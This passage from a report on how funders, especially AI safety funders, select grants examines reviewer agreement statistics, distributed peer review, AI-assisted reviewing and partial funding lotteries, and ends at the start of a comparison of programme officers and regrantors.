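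The most discouraging study of grant review has the same problem. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues recreated NIH's review panels and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. Two scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different ones. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, so they were probably of similar quality. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers cannot rank strong proposals, but only weak evidence that they cannot tell strong proposals from poor ones. AISI's panel had a task closer to ranking strong proposals, which is harder, because its 101 proposals had already passed a sift.

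NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested peer review on a full range of submissions. In 2014 it sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, that share would have been more than three-quarters. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent. Most AI safety researchers work in machine learning, and plans for future experiments are probably harder to judge than these finished papers.

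The Norwegian data suggest that better reviewers would not solve the problem of disagreement. Adjusting every score for how harsh or lenient the reviewer usually was would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Specialists picked for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. In-depth reviews reduced disagreement by 6 percent. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial, also run by Dam, in which some reviewers got reports comparing their own scores with the committee's, while others got only general information. The personal reports did not improve agreement. Adding reviewers is the most dependable way to make average scores more reliable.

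### The cost of reliable scores

Researchers conventionally call an ICC of 0.75 good. Setting R to 0.75 in the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of reviewers that each proposal needs:

k = 3(1 − r) / r

Earlier studies put the ICC of a single review between 0.17 and 0.37, so a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per proposal. The four Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14. A call with 800 proposals would therefore need 4,800 to 12,000 reviews. At an hour each, 12,000 reviews would take one person six years of full-time work.

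A funder can also work out what the extra reviews would achieve. If scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation between average scores and true scores is the square root of R. The table is for a funder that picks the 60 highest scorers out of 800, with an r of 0.23, the figure for the Research Council of Norway. The third column shows, in standard deviations, how far the true scores of those 60 exceed the average applicant's.

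| Reviewers per proposal | ICC of the average score | Advantage of the chosen 60 | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 800 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.30 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 1.51 | 4,800 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.63 | 8,000 |
| 15 | 0.82 | 1.71 | 12,000 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.89 | – |

Going from three reviewers to ten improves the selection by about a quarter and takes another 5,600 hours. At the Schmidt rate of $160,000 a year, the extra hours would cost about $450,000, less than 2 percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million. That looks like good value if the true scores are related to the quality of the resulting research.

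Finding reviewers is the harder problem. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* describes finding nine reviewers per proposal as exceptionally hard. Dam's reviewers, however, each assessed about 65 proposals in 2018, for less than $30 a review. At that rate, 185 people could write 12,000 reviews, but AI safety may not have 185 people who are qualified, willing and not applicants themselves.

Most funders save effort by screening proposals before panel review, as AISI did. A strict screen with few readers is risky because the panel never sees the good proposals it rejects. If a single reader with an ICC of 0.23 chose 101 proposals out of 800, only about 39 percent of the best 60 would reach the shortlist. With three readers, about 57 percent would.

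### Predicting good research

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong about which research will succeed. If they all liked fashionable topics, for example, the intraclass correlation (ICC) would be high even though their choices were poor.

Two studies of NIH grants reached different conclusions about how well peer review scores predict success. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) analysed about 130,000 funded grants. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues' summary, a grant that scored one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant led to 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data and found that scores predicted productivity for the top 2 percent of applications,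 but hardly at all between the top 2 percent and the top 20 percent. Scores within the top 20 percent rated 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

Both results can be true. With 130,000 grants, researchers can detect an average difference far too small to help a panel choose between two proposals, which is the choice panels usually have to make. AISI funded about 7.5 percent of its applicants, so its cut-off fell inside the range where Fang and colleagues found scores nearly useless.

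Still, both studies cover only funded grants, and nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money. The reviewers may have been good at screening out hopeless proposals. Evidence from the NeurIPS conference offers some support for this, because rejected papers usually appear elsewhere and their citations can be counted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, found that review scores did not predict citations for accepted papers but did for rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

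Grant reviewers also agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) examined 725 biomedical applications, each with two reviewers. The two agreed on whether a weak application deserved funding more than 80 percent of the time, but only about a third of the time for the top applications.

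Some researchers argue that disagreement between reviewers can be useful. Funders choose reviewers with different expertise, so one may notice a statistical mistake while another sees why the question matters. An idea that some experts love and others hate might also be more worth funding than one that everybody mildly likes. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested this on 227 funded biomedical applications. Those with better average scores earned more citations, with the best-scoring ones at about twice the normal rate for their field, but disagreement between reviewers made no difference.

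This counts against the idea, but the test included only funded applications. It therefore missed the most interesting case, an application that one reviewer loved and nine disliked, because the poor average would have ruled out funding. In the applications Barnett and colleagues studied, strong disagreement usually meant that one reviewer had given a bad score to something the others liked. A funder could learn more by letting each reviewer choose one proposal to fund regardless of its average score, then tracking those projects separately.

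For AI safety, another weakness of all these studies is that they measure success mostly by citations. They support using peer review to reject bad proposals, but give little reason to trust it to pick the best 60 of the top 150. Some funders therefore choose at random among proposals near the funding line.

### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, the people who apply to a call review one another's proposals. The European Southern Observatory tried it for allocating telescope time, where demand is often three or four times the supply, as Singh Chawla (2020) reported in *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, then used it for fellowships on how AI is changing science. It chose the method partly because the field was too new to have many established reviewers, which is true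 of much of AI safety as well. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Each applicant submits one proposal and agrees to review about eight others.
2. UKRI checks that the proposals are eligible and divides them into two pools.
3. An algorithm sends each applicant proposals from the other pool. It avoids pairs or trios of people who would review one another, and colleagues at the same institution never receive each other's proposals.
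4. Applicants have four weeks to score the proposals from 1 to 6 and write comments, which UKRI passes on unedited and without the reviewer's name.
5. Independent moderators look for low scores without good reasons and can advise UKRI to exclude a review. UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who fails to review on time, and may reject the proposals of people who review badly.
6. UKRI ranks the proposals by average score, breaks any ties by lottery and makes the final decision.

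The number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If 800 people apply and each reviews eight proposals, every proposal gets eight reviews, and the funder does not have to recruit anyone.

The process was 53 to 65 percent faster than typical UKRI calls, saving about three months, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* specifies that this is the time from the deadline to the funding decision. The ICC rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, almost exactly as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The formula also implies that a single review had an ICC of about 0.18, no better than at Dam, the Norwegian funder with the lowest ICC. The improvement came from averaging out errors across more reviewers, not from applicants being unusually consistent.

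A trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, was less encouraging. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with an ordinary expert panel on the same 140 proposals. Applicants chose ten and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. Two random selections would have shared about one. When *Applicants as Reviewers* resampled the applicants' reviews 500 times to test how stable their choices were, an average of only 5.5 of the ten original winners won again. Differences between proposals explained 9 percent of the variation in scores, so even the average of ten reviews would have a reliability (ICC) of only about 0.5. The call was interdisciplinary, which may have made the proposals harder to compare. The low overlap does not show that the applicants chose worse than the panel, because nobody yet knows which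 projects will do better.

Distributed review is quick because everyone works at the same time, but it takes more work in total. At Volkswagen it took six weeks, against 13 or 14 for the panel, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025). Dementia Researcher reported that each proposal took a median of 12.33 hours of reviewers' time, compared with 45 minutes to four hours under the panel. The funder saves money partly by giving the work to applicants, most of whom will get no grant. In return, applicants get several written reviews, which AISI's unsuccessful applicants did not. Among UKRI applicants who answered a survey, 84 percent agreed that the process had expanded their knowledge of the field and 88 percent that it had improved their grant writing.

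Applicants seem to distrust the method less than one might expect. Wonkhe's *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction* reports that those in the German trial mostly had positive expectations, though some worried afterwards about the workload and about whether their reviewers knew enough. UKRI's survey probably understates distrust, because UKRI had told people unwilling to take part in distributed review not to apply.

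Applicants who review each other's proposals could give their rivals low scores. Social Science Space reported no widespread sign of this in the German trial, where the foundation discarded outlying scores. Applicants also have little to gain from it in a large call. A person who reviews eight of 800 proposals can affect only 1 percent of their competitors, and taking two points off one of a proposal's eight scores lowers its average by a quarter of a point. But many AI safety calls are narrow enough for unfair scoring to matter. In a call with 20 applicants, the same person would score more than 40 percent of the competition.

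Dividing applicants into two pools that review each other's proposals removes the incentive to mark down competitors only if each pool has its own share of the grants. If the funder ranks both pools together, applicants can still improve their chances by marking down the other pool. But separate shares are unfair when one pool happens to contain better proposals, so the safeguard works best in large calls where the proposals are similar.

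The British government also uses distributed review to allocate time on its public AI computers. Each applicant assesses up to five proposals, according to the government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*. Judging these proposals may be easier than choosing grants, because one criterion is whether the research needs more computing power, and researchers who train models themselves should be able to tell.

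### AI-written proposals and AI reviewers

Applications to UKRI have nearly doubled since 2017, while the share it funds has fallen from 36 to 19 percent, according to Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. The number of awards has therefore hardly changed, and reviewers have about twice as much to read for each award. Chatbots make it much easier to apply, and a polished proposal is now weaker evidence that the applicant has thought hard about the project. They can't have caused the early part of the rise, though, since few people used them to write before late 2022. UKRI lets applicants use AI to help write proposals but forbids reviewers to use it, mainly because proposals are confidential.

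UKRI announced eight measures that took effect from October 2026, as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. It will use distributed review for more of its high-volume calls and interview applicants for some of the riskier awards. It will also test letting staff reject proposals before any outside expert reads them, and compare an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions UKRI made. It will also give criteria different weights, but this will change very little if reviewers' scores on every criterion rise and fall together, as at Innovate UK.

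Interviews seem the most useful of these against AI-written proposals. A researcher who merely approved a chatbot's draft may struggle to explain what would make the experiment fail, as someone who designed it could. Interviewing all 800 Alignment Project applicants for 20 minutes each would take 267 hours, but the 101 on the shortlist would take 34.

There is little direct evidence yet on rejection by staff. Stafford's *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* describes a study of whether agency staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, with UKRI as the leading participant. The predictions do not affect any decisions, and the participating schemes should finish by the end of 2026. Gallo and colleagues' results suggest that staff could screen proposals fairly well if they rejected only the weakest. AISI's first stage was much harder, because the sponsors had to find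 the best eighth.

The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed and quickly becoming outdated. Thorne and colleagues planted flaws in six real proposals, such as an inflated budget, an impossible timetable or unexplained abbreviations, and checked whether an AI reviewer would flag them. It usually noticed when a proposal did not fit the call, but missed most clarity problems. Reviewing one section at a time worked best, while a council of five AI personas did no better than a single reading. Human experts found most of the AI's comments valid but too concerned with compliance. To keep the proposals confidential, Thorne and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that runs on a single chip. Much stronger models now exist, so the flaws it missed are weak evidence of what AI would miss today.

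Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social-science projects, got better results by having AI agents compare proposals in pairs. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how more than a thousand comparisons produced a complete ranking in two days for about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual first round of human reviewing. On more than 200 past applications, the AI was as good as the human generalists at spotting the proposals that the organisation had eventually funded, even though the test favoured the generalists, who had drawn up the original shortlists. But the test measures only whether AI makes the same choices as people, including their mistakes.

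Ten AI reviews are also worth less than ten human ones. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors. They could give nearly identical scores, with an ICC close to 1, and all overlook the same fatal problem. AI safety funders have two more reasons for caution. Some of their applicants are experts in manipulating language models, and a company's model might be used to judge proposals for independent research into that company.

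Even so, a ban on AI in reviewing seems too strict for a field with so few reviewers. AI could save experts a lot of time by checking budgets, looking for earlier work and listing possible flaws, as long as a person reads every proposal and makes the decision. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project to test several such roles on funded and rejected UKRI applications, which should give better evidence than six proposals can.

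### Reviewing in a small field

In AI safety, the best reviewers are often applicants themselves or work with applicants. Yoshua Bengio, for example, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants. AISI takes conflicts of interest into account, but a funder that excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant might have hardly any experts left. Funders should therefore save experts for the proposals where their opinion is most likely to change the decision.

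For a call the size of the Alignment Project, the first sift should reject a smaller share of applicants than AISI's. If two people read each expression of interest and the funder rejected only the lower-scoring half, about 92 percent of the best 60 proposals would get through, assuming the same reliability as before. The remaining 400 applicants could then review one another. If each proposal got eight reviews as reliable as those by UKRI's applicants, the average scores would have an ICC of about 0.64. Three experts would then read each of the 100 or so proposals closest to the funding line. This would take 300 expert reviews, compared with 8,000 if all 800 proposals got ten each.

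Sifting first also improves the pool of reviewers. If all 800 applicants had reviewed one another, most reviews would have come from people whose own proposals AISI did not shortlist. UKRI has tried a similar combination in biology, using distributed review to choose which applications to its £5 million Pioneer Awards would go to an expert panel (UKRI, *Distributed Peer Review*).

When experts are scarce, a funder may have to recruit some reviewers from neighbouring fields, such as computer security or statistics. It should give every proposal a similar mix of specialists and outsiders, because Gallo and colleagues found that reviewers who rated their own expertise more highly gave harsher scores. A proposal reviewed by three specialists would therefore be at a disadvantage against one reviewed by three outsiders.

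Extensive peer review doesn't make sense for very small grants. Grantmaking.ai received nearly 18 applications for each award, so ten one-hour reviews of every application would have cost about $14,000 per award at the Schmidt rate, almost half of the average grant. For the Alignment Project, with about 13 applications per award, the same reviews would cost less than 2 percent of the average grant. A funder making $30,000 grants would do better to have two people read each application and accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

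Distributed review is also a poor choice for some misuse research. A proposal to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen may have to describe prompts that already work, and UKRI's procedure would send it to eight competing applicants bound only by a confidentiality rule. A few vetted experts should judge such proposals, even though their scores will be less reliable.

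## Lotteries among fundable proposals

Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a partial lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for unusual health research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Three panel members read each anonymous six-page application and vote on whether the idea is workable and could transform its field. A spreadsheet assigns a random number to each proposal with at least two yes votes, and the council funds these proposals in ascending order until the money runs out.

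Funders in Switzerland, Germany and Britain have since adopted versions of the idea. *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (Feliciani, Luo and Shankar, 2024) reports that none seems to have drawn winners from all applicants without review.

### Arguments for using chance

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a lottery for NIH grants. They argued that panels cannot tell which of the strong proposals will succeed, so the system is already a lottery, but one that favours some applicants over others. Under their plan, reviewers would select the top 20 to 30 percent of applications, and a computer would randomly draw the 10 percent or so that NIH could afford. Applicants who were not drawn would enter the next draw four months later without rewriting anything, and nobody could have more than one application in a draw.

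Reviewers would no longer have to meet to argue over rankings. NIH's review centre was then spending $110 million a year and holding about 2,500 panel meetings. A draw would also leave less room for favouritism and make it harder for a single hostile reviewer to block a good proposal. In their later *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) called bias perhaps the best argument for a lottery.

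Noise in review scores is a weaker reason to use a lottery than it seems. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder who trusts a full probability model of the proposals can always do at least as well without randomising. A lottery's expected value is an average over the sets of proposals it might pick, so it cannot exceed the expected value of the best set. If one proposal has a 51 percent chance of being better than another, it is still the better bet, and tossing a coin between them is only slightly worse. The case for a lottery has to rest on other benefits, such as reducing bias or changing how people apply.

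Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, make the best case that a lottery could change how people apply. In their model, each applicant has a project of some value and chooses how much effort to put into the proposal instead of research. Suppose reviewers make no mistakes and the funder can pay for 15 percent of projects. The weakest winner then has to put in effort worth as much as the grant to stay ahead of the next applicant. Stronger applicants must write equally good proposals, but they find it easier because their ideas are better.

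The table shows what the model implies when reviewers make no errors, under Gross and Bergstrom's baseline assumptions and with the best possible project worth 1. In the last column, each winner also gains 0.25 in prestige or promotion, which adds no scientific value but makes applicants compete harder.

| Method, with 15 percent funded | Value per award | Effort wasted per award | Net gain | Net gain with career rewards |
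|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best 15 percent | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Draw from the best 45 percent | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The lottery funds worse projects but does more for science overall. A one-in-three chance of a grant is worth only a third as much effort to an applicant, so the three people competing for each award together waste no more effort than one winner would if the funder could pay for the full 45 percent of proposals in the draw.

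In practice, applicants may not spend less time on their proposals. Liu and colleagues surveyed New Zealand's applicants, and 75 percent of the 126 who replied said the draw made no difference to how long they spent applying. Only 16 percent said they spent less time. But this is a weak test of the model, because New Zealand's panels rejected 308 of 394 applications between 2013 and 2019. Of the 86 that entered the draw, 56 won. Applicants were mainly competing to get past the panel, so the model predicts only a small saving, the same as if an ordinary competition funded 22 percent of applicants instead of 14 percent.

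### How wide to make the draw

A funder can draw from all proposals above a minimum standard, as New Zealand does, or fund the best proposals outright and draw only among those near the funding line. The choice greatly affects the quality of the funded proposals. For a call like the Alignment Project, with 800 proposals and 60 grants, the table shows how far the funded proposals' true scores would exceed the average applicant's, in standard deviations. It assumes that each proposal gets three reviews as reliable as those at the Research Council of Norway.

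| How the funder chooses 60 of 800 | Advantage of the chosen 60 |
|---|---|
| Top 60 by score | 1.30 |
| Top 30, plus 30 drawn from the next 60 | 1.25 |
| Top 16, plus 44 drawn from the next 88 | 1.19 |
| 60 drawn from the top 120 | 1.07 |
| 60 drawn from the top 240 | 0.80 |
| 60 drawn from the top 480 | 0.44 |

The narrowest draw loses about 4 percent of the advantage of ranking, while a draw from the top 480 loses two-thirds. These figures assume that reviewers compare strong proposals as accurately as they compare weak ones. If reviewers can barely rank the top 20 percent, as the NIH data suggest, draws within that group would lose less of the advantage than the table shows.

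A narrow draw also changes very little. In Feliciani and colleagues' simulations, lotteries that only broke ties gave nearly the same results as ordinary peer review, in both fairness and quality. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) found much the same in a real scheme, which funds the top tier outright and draws lots within the next. NERC (2025) reports that women, ethnic minority applicants and disabled applicants won funding less often than others, by about 2, 9 and 7 percentage points. A typical draw would have produced gaps of about 4, 12 and 8 points, so some of the apparent improvement was luck. Even a draw among all fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps, because it could not help people whom reviewers had already marked down.

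A narrow draw also doesn't save much money. If a ten-person panel would otherwise discuss 60 borderline proposals for 20 minutes each, the draw saves 200 hours of the panelists' time, worth about $16,000 at the Schmidt rate. That is tiny compared with the £13.5 million that 30 average Alignment Project grants would cost, although the experts' time may be harder to replace than the money.

A funder can also hold the lottery before peer review. A German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching did this in 2024, as Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. The foundation received 6,033 entries of at most 1,500 characters, selected 500 applicants by lottery to write full proposals, and funded 152 of those proposals after peer review. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2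 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if the foundation had invited full proposals from everyone. The larger figure depends on applicants' guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal.

Applicants and their collaborators still reported spending nearly 11 hours on each short entry. That came to about 65,000 hours in all, almost twice the total for the full proposals. The foundation also turned away more than 5,000 eligible entries without judging their merit. If reviewers could have read everything equally carefully, the winners' advantage over the average applicant would have been about twice as large.

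### Three ways to set the odds

The simplest design has three tiers. Reviewers score the proposals, and the funder accepts those above one threshold, rejects those below another and gives those in between an equal chance. Suppose there are eight proposals and two awards. The best proposal wins outright, and the second and third each have a 50 percent chance of the remaining award. If an extra point from one reviewer moves the fourth proposal into the draw, its chance rises from zero to one in three. The second and third proposals' chances also fall to one in three, although their scores haven't changed.

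Interval methods try to put a proposal in the draw only when reviewers are unsure whether it belongs above the line. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses this procedure:

1. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, with an interval showing how uncertain the estimate is.
2. The foundation ranks the proposals by their estimates. If it can fund k of them, it draws a provisional line at the kth estimate.
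3. It funds proposals whose whole interval is above the line and rejects those whose whole interval is below it.
4. It draws the remaining winners from proposals whose intervals include the line, with equal chances for all.

Goldberg and colleagues object that this method relies on the kind of probability model under which a funder has no need to randomise. Their alternative, MERIT, assumes no probabilities and instead uses intervals, such as the range from a proposal's lowest review score to its highest. MERIT treats one proposal as better than another if its interval is entirely higher, and treats their order as unknown if the intervals overlap. It then sets each proposal's odds of funding to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals chosen under the least favourable ranking consistent with the intervals. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

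For example, a funder who has one award for two overlapping proposals and picks one without randomising has no chance of being right if the other is better. A coin toss gives a 50 percent chance of being right whichever is better. This is a good reason to randomise for a funder who wants to guard against the worst case, but not for one who wants the best average result and is willing to estimate probabilities.

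The Clipped Linear Lottery, which Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) propose in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, avoids sudden jumps by making each proposal's chance rise steadily with its score:

1. Average each proposal's reviews to get a score, u, between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply every score by the same slope, w.
3. Add the same number, b, to every result. Treat anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1, and choose b so that the chances add up to the number of awards.
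4. Draw exactly that number of winners, giving each proposal its calculated chance.

Each proposal's chance is therefore

p = min(1, max(0, wu + b))

Goldberg and colleagues give an example with four candidates, two awards, a slope of 2 and an intercept, b, of −0.6. The scores of A and D below are illustrative, since any score up to 0.3 would rule A out and any score of at least 0.8 would guarantee D an award.

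| Candidate | Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 |

The chances add up to 2, the number of winners. To draw the winners, the funder can lay the candidates end to end on a line, giving each a length equal to their chance. B covers 0 to 0.2, C covers 0.2 to 1, and D covers 1 to 2. The funder picks a random point between 0 and 1, then takes the candidate at that point and the candidate 1 further along. D always wins, along with either B or C.

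If B's score rises to 0.5, the intercept has to fall to −0.7 to keep the total at 2. B's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and C's falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

Goldberg and colleagues used real review scores to test how far a one-point change to a single review could shift a submission's chance of selection under the interval methods. In simulations that selected 10 percent of papers from two machine-learning conferences, the largest shift was 0.31 to 0.32 under MERIT and 0.53 to 0.63 under the Swiss method. With the Swiss foundation's own scores, it was 0.47 under MERIT and 0.92 under the Swiss method. These are worst cases, and under ordinary ranking a single point can move a proposal's chance from 0 to 1. Still, a funder that adopts a lottery because small score differences mean little should not want them to matter this much.

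The Clipped Linear Lottery is more stable for the same loss of quality, but the funder still has to trade stability against quality. Suppose a call funds 60 of 800 proposals, each with three reviews on a ten-point scale. With a slope of 2, a one-point change in one review moves that proposal's chance of funding by at most 7 percentage points, but the winners' average score could be as much as one point lower than under ranking. With a slope of 10, the average score falls by at most 0.2 points, but an extra point from one reviewer could raise a proposal's chance by 37 percentage points. Goldberg and colleagues have not tested how reviewers or applicants would respond to the method.

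### Who applies and who wins

Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants by lottery among applications that its Fellows judge to meet a quality threshold. About 60 percent of applications pass. The number of applicants has risen by about 70 percent, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships that had not switched to a lottery. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the change, with an especially large increase among Asian and British Asian researchers.

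Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that after the lottery began, non-white researchers rose from 25 to 35 percent of applicants and from 19 to 34 percent of winners. Non-white applicants had been about 70 percent as likely to win as white applicants, and became 96 percent as likely. If that gap had stayed the same, the new mix of applicants would still have raised the non-white share of winners to about 27 percent. Slightly more than half of the increase therefore came from the change in who applied, and the rest from more equal success rates. The academy's later figures for Asian and Black researchers also show more applicants and winners, but the gap in success rates narrowed less.

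This is encouraging evidence about openness to outsiders, but it does not yet cover the quality of the research, and it comes from £10,000 grants with a generous threshold. The UK Metascience Unit, which studied draws near the budget cut-off, concluded that there was too little evidence to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. The two findings are compatible, because a broad, well-publicised lottery may attract people who would never hear about a tie-break.

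Applicants' support for lotteries depends partly on how they fared. In a New Zealand survey about the lottery for Explorer Grants, 78 percent of earlier winners found it acceptable, compared with 44 percent of applicants whom the panel had rejected. Overall, 63 percent of respondents accepted the lottery for these grants, but only 40 percent wanted it for other kinds of grant. A small trial at the University of Leeds put six of 26 applications into a draw for one award. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) found that participants saw modest improvements in efficiency and bias but worried about fairness and quality.

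### Measuring what a grant achieves

Lotteries let funders measure what their grants achieved in a way that ranking cannot. Winners of ordinary grants differ from losers in ability, experience and connections, so comparing them later doesn't isolate the effect of the money. In a lottery, only chance separates the two groups. *Funding by Lottery* (Barnett, 2016) points out that this makes every funding lottery a randomised trial of the grants themselves.

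Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used New Zealand's draw in this way. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and compared the winners' rate of output with the losers' as a ratio, where 1 would mean no difference.

| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
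| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The trial's statistical model gives a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies within the interval. A grant is unlikely to have doubled a researcher's publications, but it could have reduced them by a third or raised them by more than a third. That range just includes the 39 percent increase in papers that Azoulay and colleagues estimated for Hughes scientists, so the trial does not show that the grants had no effect. Philip Clarke, a co-author of the trial, told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive.

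The New Zealand trial also had little time to show an effect, because its average follow-up was shorter than the four or five years the Hughes scientists' output took to diverge from that of their peers. Researchers who lost the lottery could apply again or find money elsewhere, which would have narrowed the difference between winners and losers. Only two-thirds of the researchers agreed to take part, according to Median Watch's *Beating the panel drum*, which suggests that a private funder could make consent a condition of applying.

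Narrowing the interval for publications to about 10 percent either side of the estimate would take roughly 1,300 researchers, if their output varied as much as it did in New Zealand. The British Academy could reach that number in two rounds, since about 660 applicants now pass its threshold in each. A single draw in AI safety would include too few people, and with 120 in the pool, the interval would still run from about 27 percent below the estimate to 37 percent above it.

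But AI safety funders could measure something with a larger expected effect, such as whether researchers without a university post stay in the field. Suppose 80 percent of winners and 50 percent of losers are still doing safety research a year later. With 60 people in each group, the estimated difference would be 30 percentage points, give or take about 16, which is easily large enough to detect. The funder could also ask independent experts to judge both groups' work without knowing who had won. Comparing the groups would show how much difference a grant makes, which a list of successful projects or a count of citations can't.

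### Lotteries for AI safety grants

In AI safety, a few projects may be worth far more than all the others. Suppose a funder can afford 60 of 120 fundable proposals, of which three are worth 50 units each and the rest are worth one. Drawing all 60 at random yields 133.5 units on average. If reviewers can identify the three best, fund them outright and draw the other 57 at random, the total is 207. If reviewers choose the three no better than chance, the average is still 133.5.

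It makes sense to let reviewers exempt a few proposals from the draw, even if their judgments are often wrong. In the NIH data, scores did predict productivity for the top 2 percent of applications, which would be 16 of the Alignment Project's 800 applications. Reviewers might use the exemption for people they know, but a funder can limit this by fixing the number of exemptions in advance and publishing the reasons for each.

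Hazardous projects need a separate safety check before the draw, because the lottery selects proposals without regard to risk. For example, a proposal to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen should count as fundable only if a qualified person has judged it safe to fund.

AI-written applications are a bigger threat to a broad draw than to ranking. Suppose 100 serious proposals are competing for 30 grants, along with 400 weak ones that chatbots wrote in minutes. If reviewers pass all the serious proposals and 80 of the weak ones, a draw among those 180 would give an average of 13 grants to weak proposals. Under ranking, most of the 80 would probably score too low to win. The German method of drawing before review would be even more exposed, because every weak proposal that met the basic rules would have the same chance as a serious one.

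Limiting each person to one entry, with an identity check, would stop people from improving their odds by submitting extra applications. The funder could also go through all 180 entries in random order, interviewing applicants until it found 30 serious ones. If the interviews reliably exposed the weak proposals, this would take about 54 interviews, or 18 hours at 20 minutes each, compared with 60 hours to interview everyone.

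A lottery is most likely to beat ranking in a programme that makes many small grants of similar size and gets more good applications than it can fund. grantmaking.ai, with 581 applications for 33 grants, is a plausible candidate. It could have two people read each application, fund the best 12 outright and choose the other 21 by lottery from the next 42. One round would be too small to measure much, but three would put 126 people into the draws, about as many as in the example above. The draws would lower the quality of the grants only slightly, and after three rounds the programme's staff would know much more about whether its grants keep people in the field.

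Ranking is better than a lottery when projects are large or very different, such as a $160 million laboratory and a six-month salary. Even among similar requests, a lottery could by chance fund four near-identical projects and none on misuse. A funder with only 20 applicants would also learn little from randomising, and could use the time to talk to each of them.

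## Budgets delegated to individuals

Funders award most of the money for AI safety research without a review panel or a lottery. A programme officer at the funder finds a project, investigates it and recommends it to a few senior colleagues. Coefficient Giving, which is expected to provide more than half of the money in 2026, mainly works this way. Regranting delegates further by giving budgets to outsiders, often researchers or heads of safety organisations, who choose grants in their spare time. Manifund has run a regranting programme every year since 2023.

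The table compares the two roles, using Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* and Manifund's announcement of its 2025 programme.

| | Programme officer at Coefficient | Regrantor at Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the person | Coefficient, which hires them | Manifund, which invites them; donors can nominate others |
| What the person can do alone | Find and investigate projects; some senior staff also have a small pool for grants outside the usual approval process | Find projects, judge them and commit money from a personal budget |
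| Who can refuse a grant | Senior staff, then the body that pays | Manifund, which approves projects before paying |
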